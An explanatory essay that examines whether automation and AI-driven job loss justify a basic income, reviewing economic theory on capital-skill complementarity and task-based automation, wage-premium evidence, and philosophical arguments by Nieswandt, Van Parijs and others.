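# Does Job Loss from Automation Justify a Basic Income? The Evidence on Robots, Skilled Labour and Retraining

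## The argument from automation to a basic income

A basic income is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident of a country, with no test of income and no duty to work. Philosophers and reformers have argued for versions of it for centuries, mostly as a matter of justice or as a remedy for poverty. More recently, many people have come to favour it because they expect automation (the use of machines or software to do tasks that people did before) to remove so much paid work that wages can no longer support most households. Critics reply that machines have always destroyed some jobs while making other work more valuable, and that governments should therefore train the workers who lose out and insure them against the loss.

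In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a national commission on automation. According to the economist David Autor in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015), the commission concluded that technology "eliminates jobs, not work", but still recommended a guaranteed minimum income for each family, two years of free college or vocational education, and government jobs for the long-term unemployed. AI has revived the debate over a basic income. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) quotes several heads of AI companies on the idea, and according to *AI, the Future of Work and Why We Need to Rethink Income* (Mureithi, 2026), the German chancellor Friedrich Merz thinks it deserves serious consideration.

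### Four premises

The philosopher Katharina Nieswandt (2020), in *Automation, Basic Income and Merit*, reduces the popular argument to two premises and a conclusion. Automation will make most human work superfluous; society should support the superfluous workers; so some of the gains from automation should fund a basic income. There is a gap between supporting people who lose their work and paying everyone. To close it, an advocate has to add that the payment beats other kinds of support, and that the money exists. It also matters whether the losers could find other work. Written out in full, the argument has four premises:

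1. Automation will lower the demand for labour, and lastingly. Production theory, studies of industrial robots, employment records from the years of AI and forecasts of job loss all bear on this.
2. The people who lose cannot move into the work that machines make more valuable. The relevant evidence is in wage records, which show how far demand has shifted towards skill, and in evaluations of training, which show how many people can follow it.
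3. An unconditional payment to everyone helps the losers more than the alternatives would. Testing this means setting cash trials and permanent cash programmes against retraining and insurance for displaced workers, that is, people who lost a steady job because the employer closed, shrank or automated.
4. A country can pay for it. Economists examine this with simulations in which wages, prices, taxes and investment all adjust, and with models of an economy where machines do nearly everything.

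Korinek (2024) argues in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* that advanced AI will diminish the role of labour and may put the value of education in doubt. If education does lose its value, training will not help people find work. The economic historian Robert Skidelsky, writing for Project Syndicate, argues that where there are too few skilled jobs for people to move to, a government cannot help them by topping up their wages, because they have none.

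All four premises have to be true of the same economy at the same time, which is harder than it looks. If the fall in demand is brief, unemployment insurance may cover it. A basic income is easiest to fund once machines produce most of what people need. Until then, the tax base includes wages, and some workers may work less once the payments begin. Nieswandt reports that the economist Dominik Enste shares this worry. Enste thinks that if a country introduced a basic income before automation had made most work unnecessary, too many people would stop working for the country to fund it.

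### What counts as a basic income

In *Basic income*, the political philosopher Philippe Van Parijs and the political scientist Yannick Vanderborght list three features that set the policy apart from existing minimum-income schemes. Each person receives it individually, whoever else lives in the household; rich and poor alike receive it; and nobody has to work or look for work in return. They leave the amount open, but mention proposals of about €600 a month for Belgium and €500 for France, and note that such proposals often fall below the official poverty line. Nieswandt counts a payment as a basic income only if it covers basic needs. The amount matters for the automation argument because €600 a month does not replace a lost salary, and a payment that did would cost several times as much.

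Several other policies resemble a basic income, and public debate often runs them together.

| Policy | Who receives it | Condition | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | Every adult or resident | None | Regular cash, whatever the person earns |
| Negative income tax | People with incomes below a set level | Low income | Cash through the tax system, shrinking as earnings rise |
| Guaranteed income trial | A selected group, usually poor | Selection for the experiment | Regular cash, usually for a limited time |
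| Unemployment insurance | People who have lost a job | Past employment and, usually, a search for work | Temporary cash, often tied to the old wage |
| Universal basic capital | Everyone who reaches adulthood | None | A single lump sum |

The negative income tax is the policy most similar to a basic income. If a country guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents of it for each dollar earned, someone who earns $10,000 receives $7,000 and ends up with $17,000. If the country instead pays everyone $12,000 and taxes all earnings at 50%, the same person receives $12,000, pays $5,000 in tax, and again ends up with $17,000. The two policies can therefore leave every household with the same income. But under a basic income, the government pays people before assessing their earnings, and it collects and pays out much more money.

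Guaranteed income trials cause the most confusion. Marketplace's *Could UBI help in a time of job disruptions from AI?* (2026) applies the word "universal" to pilot programmes in the San Francisco Bay Area that paid a selected group roughly $1,300 a month for one year. A universal basic income would go to the whole population permanently. The difference matters mainly because, as Nieswandt points out, few people would quit a job for a payment they know will stop.

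### The case for complementarity

Four terms recur in the dispute. A machine is a substitute for a kind of labour if it lowers demand for that labour, and a complement if it raises demand. An excavator is a substitute for people who dig with shovels and a complement to people who can drive one. The skill premium is the percentage by which skilled workers' pay exceeds that of less skilled workers. If graduates earn $30 an hour and everyone else earns $20, the premium is 50%. The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers rather than to the owners of capital. A bakery that has $100,000 left after paying for flour and power, and pays its staff $60,000 of it, has a labour share of 60%. If a new oven lets the owner sell the same bread with half the payroll, the share falls to 30%. The labour share can fall without mass unemployment, and Trammell and Ho warn that the owners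 of capital may take a much larger part of income even if many well-paid jobs survive advanced AI.

Autor argues that journalists and even experts overstate how much machines substitute for workers and ignore how machines complement them. Most jobs consist of many tasks, and when machines take over some of them, the rest usually become more valuable. He illustrates this with the economist Michael Kremer's model of production as a chain in which one failed link ruins the product, as a failed rubber O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. If four links in a five-link chain are machines that each work 90% of the time, all four work together about 66% of the time (0.9⁴), so in a third of cases the product fails however well the human at the fifth link does. If each machine's reliability rises to 99%, all four work together 96% of the time, which makes any improvement in the human's reliability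 worth almost 50% more.

Autor's best-known case is bank tellers, which he takes from the economist James Bessen. The number of cash machines in the United States grew from about 100,000 to 400,000 between 1995 and 2010, while the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1980 to around 550,000 in 2010. Each branch needed over a third fewer tellers, but branches became cheaper to run, and banks increased the number of urban branches by over 40%. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling loans and credit cards. Deregulation also encouraged banks to open branches, and tellers shrank as a share of the workforce. The case therefore shows that substitution and complementarity can roughly cancel out, but it provides little evidence of how often they do.

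Autor accepts that not everyone gains from automation. A teller who can count money but cannot sell is unlikely to do well in a modern bank. Even workers whose tasks become more valuable may gain little if many others can do the same tasks and move into the work. Workers' gains also depend on demand for the product growing, or on people spending the money they save on something else that takes labour to make. For this reason, Autor considers education and training central to any long-term strategy. He recalls that between 1900 and 1940, as work moved off the farm, the United States became the first country to provide universal high school education, an adjustment he describes as slow and expensive.

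The reasoning about links in a chain works only while humans still perform some of the links. Autor expected that they would, because machines were poor at tasks that need flexibility, judgement and common sense, which people perform without being able to state the rules. Language models now do a great deal of this work, so this part of the article is more dated than the rest. Autor also accepted that if machines did make human labour superfluous, the chief economic problem would be how to distribute wealth, but in 2015 he thought the problem was still scarcity.

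A similar exchange took place among computer scientists. In *My Robot Wants Your Job—YES*, Nieto Gómez and Lewis (2016) argued that robots would displace knowledge workers, that no new jobs would replace the old ones, and that society would need a basic income guarantee. Their colleague Peter Denning replied in Ubiquity's *My Robot Wants Your Job—NO*. Denning thinks their prediction rests on the fallacy of fixed work, the belief that an economy needs a set amount of work and that machines can only reduce what is left for people. He expects people to move into what he calls design work, which means finding creative ways around the problems that arise when technologies don't work as intended. He prefers education backed by government safety nets to a guarantee that, by his figures, would cost the United States $3.6 trillion a year. He concedes that nobody can prove that new jobs will outnumber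 the lost ones. An advocate of basic income can also avoid the fallacy by arguing that machines will do the new work too. Denning's answer, that machines can't do design work, is a forecast about technology.

Henning Meyer takes a different line in Social Europe's *No Need For Basic Income* (2017). He leaves open whether mass job loss will come and denies that a basic income would be the right response if it did. Work gives people self-esteem and a structure to their lives as well as money. People who spend years outside the labour market lose the skills to return. Advocates like to say that anyone who wants more than the basic amount can work a few days a week, but in a world without enough jobs that option disappears, and a class of people stays stuck at the minimum. Meyer proposes five policies instead:

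- schooling that puts creative, analytical and social skills ahead of memorising
- shorter hours, to share out the work that remains
- a job guarantee, with the state as employer of last resort and retraining built in
- a broader tax base to pay for it
- wider ownership of capital, through employee shares and public investment funds

Of Meyer's proposals, only schooling and retraining depend on demand for human skill. Shared hours and shared ownership would still make sense if most of that demand disappeared, so Meyer can oppose a basic income without relying on Autor's optimism.

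### Why pay everyone?

Meyer also questions why a universal payment should be the answer to a specific problem. If one adult in ten loses work to machines, a budget that gives every adult $1,000 a month could instead give $10,000 a month to each of those who lost work. The government can tax back part of what it pays to people who don't need it, but Meyer doubts that existing tax systems would recover all of it.

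The usual argument for paying everyone rather than only the poor is that targeted schemes fail to reach many of the people entitled to them. Van Parijs and Vanderborght cite a French government estimate that only about half of those entitled to France's means-tested minimum income received it, and that 80% would be an ambitious goal. The rest did not know about it or were too ashamed or discouraged to apply. An automatic payment to all residents needs no application. Van Parijs and Vanderborght also argue that a universal payment makes low-paid work more worthwhile. A scheme that tops up poor households to a fixed level withdraws a euro of benefit for each euro earned, which amounts to a 100% tax on a low-paid job. People keep a basic income when they take work, so even an insecure job is worth trying. They also point out that much of the expense would be recovered in tax from the same households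 that received the money.

This reply is strong for the long-term poor but weaker for displaced workers, because the French figure describes a means-tested benefit, and an employee who has just lost a steady job already appears in payroll and insurance records. But automation can also hurt people who never lose a job, such as a graduate whom no firm hires or a freelance translator whose rates fall by half. Unemployment insurance serves these people poorly. Uncertainty provides another argument for a basic income. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026) judge the nature, timing and size of AI's economic effects to be highly uncertain, and conclude that policies that work across different scenarios would be especially valuable. A payment to everyone requires no forecast of who will lose. But unemployment insurance also expands automatically when layoffs rise, and costs little when they don't.

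### Nieswandt's shoe factory

Nieswandt disputes the first premise with the example of a shoe factory. Its 100 workers each take 12 minutes to stitch a shoe, so the factory makes 2,000 pairs in an eight-hour shift. A new robot can do the stitching in six minutes, leaving six minutes of finishing to a human. The owner could buy 100 robots and send everyone home after four hours on full pay, buy 50 robots and dismiss half the workers, or buy 100 robots and keep everyone for the full shift. The third option yields 4,000 pairs and twice the profit of the second, if the profit per pair stays the same. Nieswandt concludes that owners in a competitive market will choose to make more shoes, so automation leads to neither leisure nor mass unemployment. Even a cooperative that preferred shorter days could not keep them, because its labour cost per pair would soon be double that of its rivals. In Nieswandt's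 view, people have gained free time through strikes and laws, such as those behind the eight-hour day.

The result depends on demand, and Nieswandt admits that a saturated market would change it. Once every factory has the robots, the price might halve, and then all the workers keep their jobs only if customers buy at least twice as many shoes. Demand for farm products did not grow enough to preserve farm jobs. By Autor's figures, agriculture employed 41% of American workers in 1900 and 2% in 2000. Total employment held up because people spent their growing incomes on other things, which also took workers to produce.

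The real dispute is over whether that will remain true. Nieswandt considers the objection that AI might take over each new occupation as it appears, but dismisses it as speculative, citing a consensus among researchers that neural networks would stay confined to narrow, repetitive tasks. General-purpose language models have since made that claim outdated.

Nieswandt also rejects the argument that a basic income would keep the economy supplied with customers. Mureithi (2026), in *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, attributes this argument to the futurist Martin Ford, who says that if jobs no longer give consumers purchasing power, something else must. Nieswandt replies that if only the robot owners have any wealth left, they must fund the whole payment that their former workers use to buy the shoes the owners sell, so they might as well give the shoes away. Her reply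 refutes the idea that owners would profit from the arrangement, but it does not answer the argument that a government should tax them because people without wages have to eat.

Her last criticism is moral. The automation argument, she says, treats the owners of the machines as entitled to all the income from them, and supports everyone else because they cannot find work, which is how governments justify welfare payments today. In an earlier popular version for the World Economic Forum, *The Automation Argument for a basic income. Does it add up?*, she calls such a payment charity and says it would not bring greater economic justice. Mureithi, who favours a basic income, sees a similar weakness in justifying it narrowly as compensation for lost jobs, and prefers the broader argument that everyone should share in the wealth AI creates.

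### Defences that do not need the robots

Nieswandt rejects only the automation argument and accepts that other arguments for a basic income may be sound. Van Parijs made the best-known of these in *Real Freedom for All* (1995), which *Justifying Basic Income* (1996) reviews. He argued that policy should aim for real freedom, mainly through a basic income set at the highest sustainable level. Real freedom means having the resources to do what one might want to do, as well as being allowed to do it. A parent who is legally free to stay at home with a child but cannot afford to does not have real freedom.

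Van Parijs and Vanderborght (2019), in *Ethically Justifiable, Economically Sustainable, Politically Achievable?*, base their case for a basic income on inheritance. They write that it is "emphatically not based" on the coming of the robots, and they share the scepticism about sensational forecasts. They argue that people in a rich country owe most of what they earn to the inventions and labour of earlier generations, and to other advantages they did nothing to create. The labour market distributes these gifts very unequally, and they hold that fairness requires a society to share them among all its members.

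A long-standing objection to a basic income is that able-bodied people should not live off the work of others. Van Parijs and Vanderborght answer that although everyone would receive the same basic income, a factory worker would still have a higher total income than a surfer who does no paid work. They also argue that the principle of reciprocity, under which those who benefit ought to contribute, applies to particular joint undertakings, such as a street party or a shared household, and not to what each person should have to start with. They concede that this distinction needs refining, and they raise the fair question of whether producing for a market is also a joint undertaking.

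Technology still has a place in this defence. Van Parijs told Alain Bloëdt of *The Progressive Post* that technical change and globalisation together make earning power more unequal but do not reduce the amount of work. Software developers and footballers earn far more than before, while other people, some of them highly qualified, find that their qualifications have lost their market value. This inequality strengthens the case for a basic income, but the case does not depend on it. Employment statistics could therefore refute the automation argument without refuting this one. The premise about money does depend on evidence, because anyone who asks for the highest basic income that a country can sustain has to know how people will work, save and invest once the payments and taxes are in place.

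## Theory: when machines replace labour and when they raise the value of skill

Advocates of the automation argument expect machines to lower the demand for labour, while their critics expect machines to raise the demand for skill. Economists have two main theories of when each happens. The older theory divides workers by education and compares how easily machines can replace each group. The newer one divides work into tasks and traces how wages change when a machine takes over a task from people.

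### Capital-skill complementarity

In 1969 the economist Zvi Griliches compared manufacturing in American regions with different mixes of skilled and unskilled workers and found that machines replaced unskilled labour more easily than skilled labour. Economists call this pattern capital-skill complementarity. Where it holds, adding machines raises the skill premium, which is the wage of skilled workers relative to that of unskilled workers.

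The best-known version of the theory comes from *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality* (Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues, 2000). In the preceding decades, the number of American graduates had grown much faster than the number of other workers. This should have lowered graduates' relative pay, but the skill premium had risen. Earlier economists attributed this to an unobserved change in technology that favoured skill. Krusell and colleagues found that they could explain most of the movement in the premium over 30 years using only measurable quantities of labour and machinery.

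Their explanation depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms replace one input with another when relative prices change. If the elasticity is zero, firms use the two inputs in fixed proportions, such as one driver per bus.

The model has four inputs: buildings and other structures (B), equipment (K), skilled labour (S) and unskilled labour (U). It combines them in three stages, each nested inside the next:

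1. X = [λK^ρ + (1 − λ)S^ρ]^(1/ρ). Equipment and skilled labour form a bundle, X, such as an engineer with a computer.
2. Z = [μU^σ + (1 − μ)X^σ]^(1/σ). That bundle and unskilled labour form a larger bundle, Z.
3. Y = A × B^α × Z^(1 − α). Buildings and the larger bundle produce national output, Y, at a general level of technology, A.

The parameters λ, μ and α set the weight of each input, and ρ and σ determine how easily inputs replace each other. The elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour is 1/(1 − ρ), which Krusell and colleagues estimated at 0.67 from American data for 1963 to 1992. The elasticity between unskilled labour and the bundle of equipment and skilled labour is 1/(1 − σ), which they estimated at 1.67. With these estimates, if equipment becomes 10% cheaper relative to skilled labour, firms use only about 7% more equipment per skilled worker. If the bundle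 becomes 10% cheaper relative to unskilled labour, they use about 19% more of it per unskilled worker.

These two numbers explain why cheaper equipment raises the skill premium. Suppose the price of computers falls. Firms buy more of them, and since computers are poor replacements for engineers, each engineer's work becomes more valuable. Engineers with computers can replace clerks fairly easily, so firms use more engineers and computers for each clerk they employ. Leaving aside changes in how efficient each group is, the model gives the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay as:

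skilled wage ÷ unskilled wage = c × [λ(K/S)^ρ + 1 − λ]^((σ − ρ)/ρ) × (U/S)^(1 − σ)

Here c is a constant. The middle term rises with the amount of equipment per skilled worker whenever σ is greater than ρ, and the last term falls as skilled workers become more plentiful. If equipment earns a third of the bundle's income, the original estimates imply that 10% more equipment raises the pay ratio by about 3%. Adding 10% more skilled workers, each with as much equipment as before, lowers it by about 6%. The pay ratio can therefore rise along with the number of skilled workers only if equipment grows much faster than they do. It did in the United States, which had more than eighty times as much equipment in 2019 as in 1963, according to *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share* (Ohanian, Orak and Shen, 2021).

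In this model, unskilled workers lose only relative to graduates. Extra equipment makes them more productive too, so their real pay should rise, but more slowly. Giovanni Violante, who co-wrote the 2000 paper, raised this as a difficulty in a lecture, because the real wages of unskilled Americans stagnated for decades. Violante (2022) offers three possible explanations. Productivity may have stagnated in the industries that make consumer goods. Weaker labour-market institutions, such as a lower real minimum wage, may have held pay down. The nesting may also be wrong, and equipment may belong in a bundle with unskilled labour, in which case more equipment could lower unskilled workers' pay. The choice of nesting matters a great deal for the debate over a basic income, because the original nesting makes it mathematically impossible for more machinery to reduce anyone's real wage, whatever the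 data show.

### Later estimates

Later studies using newer data found similar numbers. Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2020) extended the data to 2017 and estimated elasticities of about 1.71 and 0.76. Ohanian and colleagues extended the data to 2019 and found 1.76 and 0.76. Equipment and skilled labour remain hard to substitute for each other, though a little less so than before.

Ohanian and colleagues attribute the difference to rapid growth in equipment and a fall in the labour share. Equipment prices fell by an average of 6.6% a year after 1992, compared with 4.3% before, and firms bought much more of it. Under the original elasticities, this would have made skilled workers productive enough to raise the labour share from an average of 69% to about 78% by 2019. The measured share fell instead, so the new estimates imply weaker complementarity between equipment and skilled labour. They suggest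 that equipment, such as AI, may now be replacing some skilled jobs. In the published version (2023), they find much stronger complementarity when they count only information and communications technology, but the model still misses a three-point fall in the labour share since 2000. The model is therefore a better guide to inequality between graduates and other workers than to how much workers as a whole lose to the owners of capital.

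The agreement between these studies is also weaker evidence than it looks, because they use the same method on overlapping data from one country. Equipment grew throughout the period, but other changes that favour graduates, such as new ways of organising firms, may have spread at the same time, and national figures make it hard to separate their effects. Violante replies that when economists add a separate trend in favour of skill to the model, the trend's estimated effect is close to zero.

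Berlingieri, Boeri and colleagues (2024), in *Capital-skill complementarity in firms and in the aggregate economy*, avoided this problem by using records from French firms between 1997 and 2007. Oil prices affect the cost of shipping machinery, especially for firms that import from far away, so they could isolate changes in equipment prices that were unrelated to a firm's demand for graduates. They found complementarity, but an order of magnitude less than in the original paper. A 1% fall in the price of equipment raised the skill premium, the ratio of skilled to unskilled pay, by 0.06%, so even halving the price would raise it by only about 4%. When they applied the original method to France, they got results similar to the American ones, which suggests that the gap comes from the method rather than the country. Most of the growth in demand for French graduates came from changes that equipment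 prices do not explain. The critics of a basic income are thus right that equipment has favoured skilled workers, but it may have done so much less than the national estimates imply.

Complementarity also varies between industries. *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality* (Valdes-Bobes, 2025) estimated the model separately for 53 American industries and found complementarity in 44 of them. Violante describes a study by Curtis and colleagues that found the opposite in manufacturing plants, where demand for production workers rose when tax breaks made equipment cheaper. That can be consistent with complementarity in the country as a whole, because manufacturing is a small and shrinking part of the economy and production can shift between firms and industries that use different mixes of labour.

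Another possibility is that skilled workers are valuable mainly while a technology is new, because they learn to use it faster. Their wage premium would then fade as others caught up, and so would much of the return on training. Violante cites evidence from American industries that skill matters more for using information technology than for adopting it, which suggests that the return on training would last longer.

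*People and Machines* (Lafortune, Lewis and Tessada, 2019), a study of American manufacturing from 1860 to 1930, provides the most useful evidence for thinking about AI. Immigrants tended to settle where their compatriots already lived, so national waves of immigration changed the share of literate workers in some counties much more than in others. Lafortune and colleagues used these differences to see how factories adjusted their capital to the workers available. Until about 1890, capital complemented both literate and illiterate workers, but the illiterate more. After that, it complemented literate workers and replaced illiterate ones. An earlier study they cite describes canning firms that tried to undercut the wages of skilled cannery workers by bringing in machines that low-skilled workers could maintain.

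The change had large effects on pay. Lafortune and colleagues simulated the arrival of immigrants after 1897, which raised the relative supply of illiterate labour by 35%. With the technology of the time, the relative wages of illiterate workers would have fallen by at most 7%, because firms slowed their investment in machines that would have replaced these workers. With the older technology, their relative wages could have fallen by as much as 35%. Literacy is a crude measure of skill, especially for engineers and managers, but the study shows that the relationship between machines and skill can reverse within a generation.

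### From skills to tasks

An elasticity summarises what the machines of a certain period could do, but it does not explain why the relationship changed around 1890 or show whether AI might change it again. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) adds that a single figure for capital covers too many kinds of machine to show much about AI, and that production functions cannot represent tasks moving from people to machines.

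The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have done the most to develop an alternative to the standard model of skill-biased technology, in which new technology simply makes skilled workers more productive. *Unpacking Skill Bias* (2020) criticises that model, and an article for the World Economic Forum (2020) summarises their objection. The model implies that American productivity should have grown by about 2% a year since 1963, and low-skilled workers' wages by about 1%. Productivity actually grew by about 1.2% a year, and low-skilled workers' real wages have fallen since the 1970s.

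In *Low-Skill and High-Skill Automation* (2018), Acemoglu and Restrepo treat production as a list of tasks, ordered from simple to complex. Low-skilled and high-skilled workers can do any task, machines can do some of them, and firms choose whichever is cheapest. High-skilled workers have their greatest advantage in the complex tasks. Automation affects wages in two opposite ways.

Automating a task affects workers in two ways. The first is displacement. Firms give the task to a machine, and the people who used to do it compete for the remaining tasks, which pushes down their pay. The second is the productivity effect. The machine is cheaper, so costs fall, output grows, and firms need more of all the other tasks, including those that people still do.

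Automation can reduce labour's share of national income and still raise total wages, provided national income grows enough. Total wages equal the labour share multiplied by national income. Suppose workers earn 60 out of a national income of 100, and automation reduces their share from 60% to 54%. National income must then grow to about 111 for workers to still earn 60. If it grows only to 105, they earn 56.7, and if it grows to 120, they earn 64.8.

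The cheaper a machine is than the worker it replaces, the more income grows. Suppose a cashier costs a shop $20 an hour. A self-service machine that does the same work for $19 replaces the cashier but saves the shop only $1 an hour, whereas one that costs $2 saves $18. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) calls technologies like the $19 machine "so-so". They are cheap enough for firms to adopt but raise output too little to create much demand for the displaced workers elsewhere, so workers have more to fear from them than from much better machines that do the same tasks.

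The third part of the theory is reinstatement, the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage over machines. In the example above, enough new tasks could bring the labour share back from 54% to 60%. Acemoglu and Restrepo show that new tasks always raise the demand for labour, but they may not arrive as fast as machines take over old ones. Using three decades of American data, they attribute slower employment growth to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

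The task model also clears up a common confusion about technology that "augments" workers. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025), in *Tasks At Work*, distinguish four kinds of technology, which have different effects:

| What the technology does | Example | Effect on real wages | Effect on the labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes workers better at a task they already do | A better drill | Usually small; the workers concerned can lose | Unclear |
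| Makes machines better at a task they already do | New stock-control software in place of old | Rises | Small and unclear |
| Lets machines take over a task from workers | A welding robot | Can fall for the displaced workers | Falls |
| Creates a new task for workers | Computer-assisted design | Tends to rise for all groups | Rises |

Technology that makes workers more productive can still reduce demand for them. If a better drill lets one worker do what two did before, and customers don't want many more holes, firms need fewer drillers. So even if AI augments workers rather than replacing them, their pay may not rise.

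Acemoglu and colleagues also tested the theory on 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, age, sex, race and place of birth. Between 1980 and 2016, a group that lost 10% of its tasks to automation saw its wages fall by 12% relative to other groups. A group that gained 10% in new tasks saw its relative wages rise by 8.5%. These comparisons cannot show whether automation made the average worker richer or poorer, because they leave out any gain that all groups share.

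Automation can also lower skilled workers' wages in this model. Acemoglu and Restrepo considered machines that take over complex tasks, such as accounting, paralegal work and radiology. Skilled workers who lose these tasks move to simpler ones and compete with less skilled people, so the wages of both groups can fall. Skilled workers lose more, so automating their work narrows inequality, while automating unskilled work widens it.

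Automation's effect on wages also changes over time. When firms first automate, they all want machines at once, which raises the price of capital and reduces the savings from automation. Later the supply of capital catches up and the savings grow. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation raises total wages in the long run, although workers whose tasks were automated may still earn less than before. This result gives little support to the first premise of the automation argument, that demand for labour as a whole will fall permanently, but it does support the weaker claim that some workers can suffer lasting losses. The result assumes that people keep a good part of the tasks, so an economy where machines can do nearly everything needs a different analysis.

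### Welders and technicians

A small example shows how the two theories fit together. Suppose everyone earns a wage of 1 and a factory sells metal frames at cost. Making 100 frames takes 10 welders and 5 technicians, so 100 frames cost 15. Then robots that cost 4 per 100 frames replace all the welders, and the cost and price of 100 frames both fall to 9.

The number of technician jobs depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly sales respond to price. If the elasticity is 2, sales rise by a factor of (15/9)², to 278 frames, and technician jobs rise from 5 to 13.9. If it is 0.5, sales rise by a factor of (15/9)^0.5, to 129 frames, and technician jobs rise to 6.5. In both cases the robots complement skilled labour, but total jobs at the factory fall below the original 15.

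The price of the robots also matters. If they had cost 9.5, the result would have been so-so automation. They would still have replaced every welder, but 100 frames would have cost 14.5, and there would have been only 5.4 technician jobs even with the higher elasticity. If the robots had cost 1, the same elasticity would have produced 31 technician jobs, more than twice the original workforce. With the lower elasticity, even free robots would have left fewer than nine jobs.

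Now suppose that AI learns to do half of the technicians' tasks at negligible cost. Each 100 frames then requires 2.5 technicians and costs 6.5. If the elasticity of demand is 2, technician jobs fall from 13.9 to 13.3. If it is 0.5, they fall from 6.5 to 3.8, which is fewer than before the robots came, even though the technicians' training has not changed. An economist who studied the factory after the robots arrived would have concluded that machines complement skill, but that conclusion would not have held for AI. Whether machines complement skilled workers depends on which tasks the machines cannot yet do.

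The same technology can be good for a group at first and bad for it later. In this factory, technician jobs grow as AI takes over technicians' tasks only while the elasticity of demand, multiplied by technicians' share of the cost, is greater than 1. After the robots arrive that share is 5/9, so with an elasticity of 2 the product is 1.11. Technician jobs therefore rise slightly, from 13.9 to 14.1, when AI takes over a fifth of their tasks. The product has then fallen to exactly 1, and each further task that AI takes over reduces technician jobs. Early reports that AI is helping an occupation therefore don't rule out later losses, even if nothing changes except how much of the work AI can do.

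The example leaves out the rest of the economy. Spending on other things can create jobs, as it did when farm work disappeared, and building the robots also takes labour. With the lower elasticity, customers' spending on frames falls from 15 to 11.6, which leaves them 3.4 more for other things. With the higher elasticity, it rises to 25, so they have to buy less of other things.

### Models of AI

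Recent models of AI have begun to drop the assumption that machines favour educated workers. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) keeps it for traditional machinery but assumes that AI complements manual labour more than cognitive labour. Although this is an assumption rather than a finding, it shows how far economists' expectations have moved since 2000.

*The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026) divides workers by whether AI replaces or complements them, rather than by education. In its model, AI is a perfect substitute for the replaceable workers, so their wage equals the cost of having AI do the same work. As AI improves, the pay of complementary workers rises relative to theirs. The ratio between the two wages does not depend on the size of each group. This is good news for retraining, because people who move into complementary work do not reduce its wage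 premium. In the model of Krusell and colleagues, they do reduce the premium, through the term for the supply of skill.

Acemoglu and Loebbing (2026), in *Automation and Polarization*, find that firms automate tasks of medium complexity when low-skilled workers are cheap and machines are expensive to use for simple tasks. Employment and wages then polarise between the top and the bottom. Minimum wages make this pattern less likely because they make it more worthwhile to automate the simplest jobs. As machines improve further, the skill premium does not move steadily in one direction.

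### What theory cannot settle

The task model is the better guide to AI, because it allows for skilled workers losing and does not imply that everyone gains. But this flexibility also makes it compatible with almost any outcome. Whether automation raises or lowers a group's wages depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices, how much cheaper the machines are than workers, and how quickly new tasks appear. None of these numbers can be derived from theory, and the pace of new tasks is the hardest to predict.

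Theory also does not establish whether workers who lose their jobs can move into the ones in demand. In the factory with the higher elasticity, the robots eliminate 10 welding jobs and create about 9 for technicians, so retraining could in principle place almost all the welders. With the lower elasticity, there are only one or two new jobs for the same 10 welders, and retraining cannot create places at that factory for the rest. Once AI does half the technicians' work, the lower elasticity leaves some of the original technicians looking for work too. Even where the jobs exist, the calculation assumes that any welder can become a technician once somebody has paid for the course, regardless of the welder's age, savings or aptitude, or how far away the new job is.

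## Wage records: what the skill premium shows

Economists can't observe the demand for skill directly, so they infer it from wage and education records, which governments have kept for decades. If the number of graduates grows and their relative pay doesn't fall, employers must want more of them. Much of the evidence that technology has favoured educated workers rests on this inference, as does much of the case for responding to automation with education.

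### Inferring demand from pay and supply

The standard method comes from Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*. They took 25 consecutive years of American household surveys, which covered about 1.4 million workers, and sorted everyone into two kinds of labour, college and high school. A worker who had started college but not finished counted as 0.69 of a high school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate, because that mix best matched how such workers' wages moved. Their equation is:

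log(w₁/w₂) = (1/σ) × [D − log(x₁/x₂)]

Here w₁/w₂ is the ratio of graduates' pay to high school workers' pay, x₁/x₂ is the ratio of the labour they supply, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between the two groups. Relative demand, D, is the log of the number of graduates per high school worker that employers would hire if both cost the same. More relative demand for graduates raises the premium, and more relative supply lowers it. Both effects are weaker when σ is large, because employers who can easily swap one group for the other will not pay much extra for either.

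Suppose the supply of graduates rises by 20% relative to other workers and the premium stays flat. The left side of the equation has not changed, so D must have risen by as much as the log of relative supply did, which is log(1.2), or 0.18. Relative demand has also grown by 20%, whatever the elasticity. The elasticity matters when the premium changes. If demand had stood still, the extra graduates would have cut the pay ratio by about 12% at Katz and Murphy's estimate of 1.41, so a graduate who used to earn 75% more than a high school worker would earn only 54% more. If supply grows by 20% and the pay ratio rises by 10%, demand must have grown by 37% with an elasticity of 1.41, but by 76% with an elasticity of 4.

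Between 1963 and 1987 the relative supply of graduates grew by about 4.5% a year, while their relative pay had almost no long-run trend. Katz and Murphy concluded that demand had grown at about the same rate as supply. Assuming that demand grew steadily, they could explain most of the ups and downs in the premium by changes in how fast supply grew. In the 1970s graduates entered the workforce unusually fast, and among workers in their first five years the pay ratio fell from 1.61 in 1969 to 1.44 in 1979. Then the inflow slowed, and by 1987 the ratio had reached 1.82.

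The weak point is D, the demand term, which is whatever remains after accounting for supply. Katz and Murphy also tried to measure demand directly, using the growth of industries and occupations that employ many graduates. This explained only about a third of the growth in demand that the equation implied. They were also sceptical of an elasticity estimated from 25 yearly observations that are not independent of each other. Another problem is that graduates may have become more or less able over time. Katz and Murphy checked this by following the same generations of workers, whose premiums moved in much the same way. However, Bozkurt (2015), in a doctoral thesis that lets skill levels change, found a much smaller role for demand.

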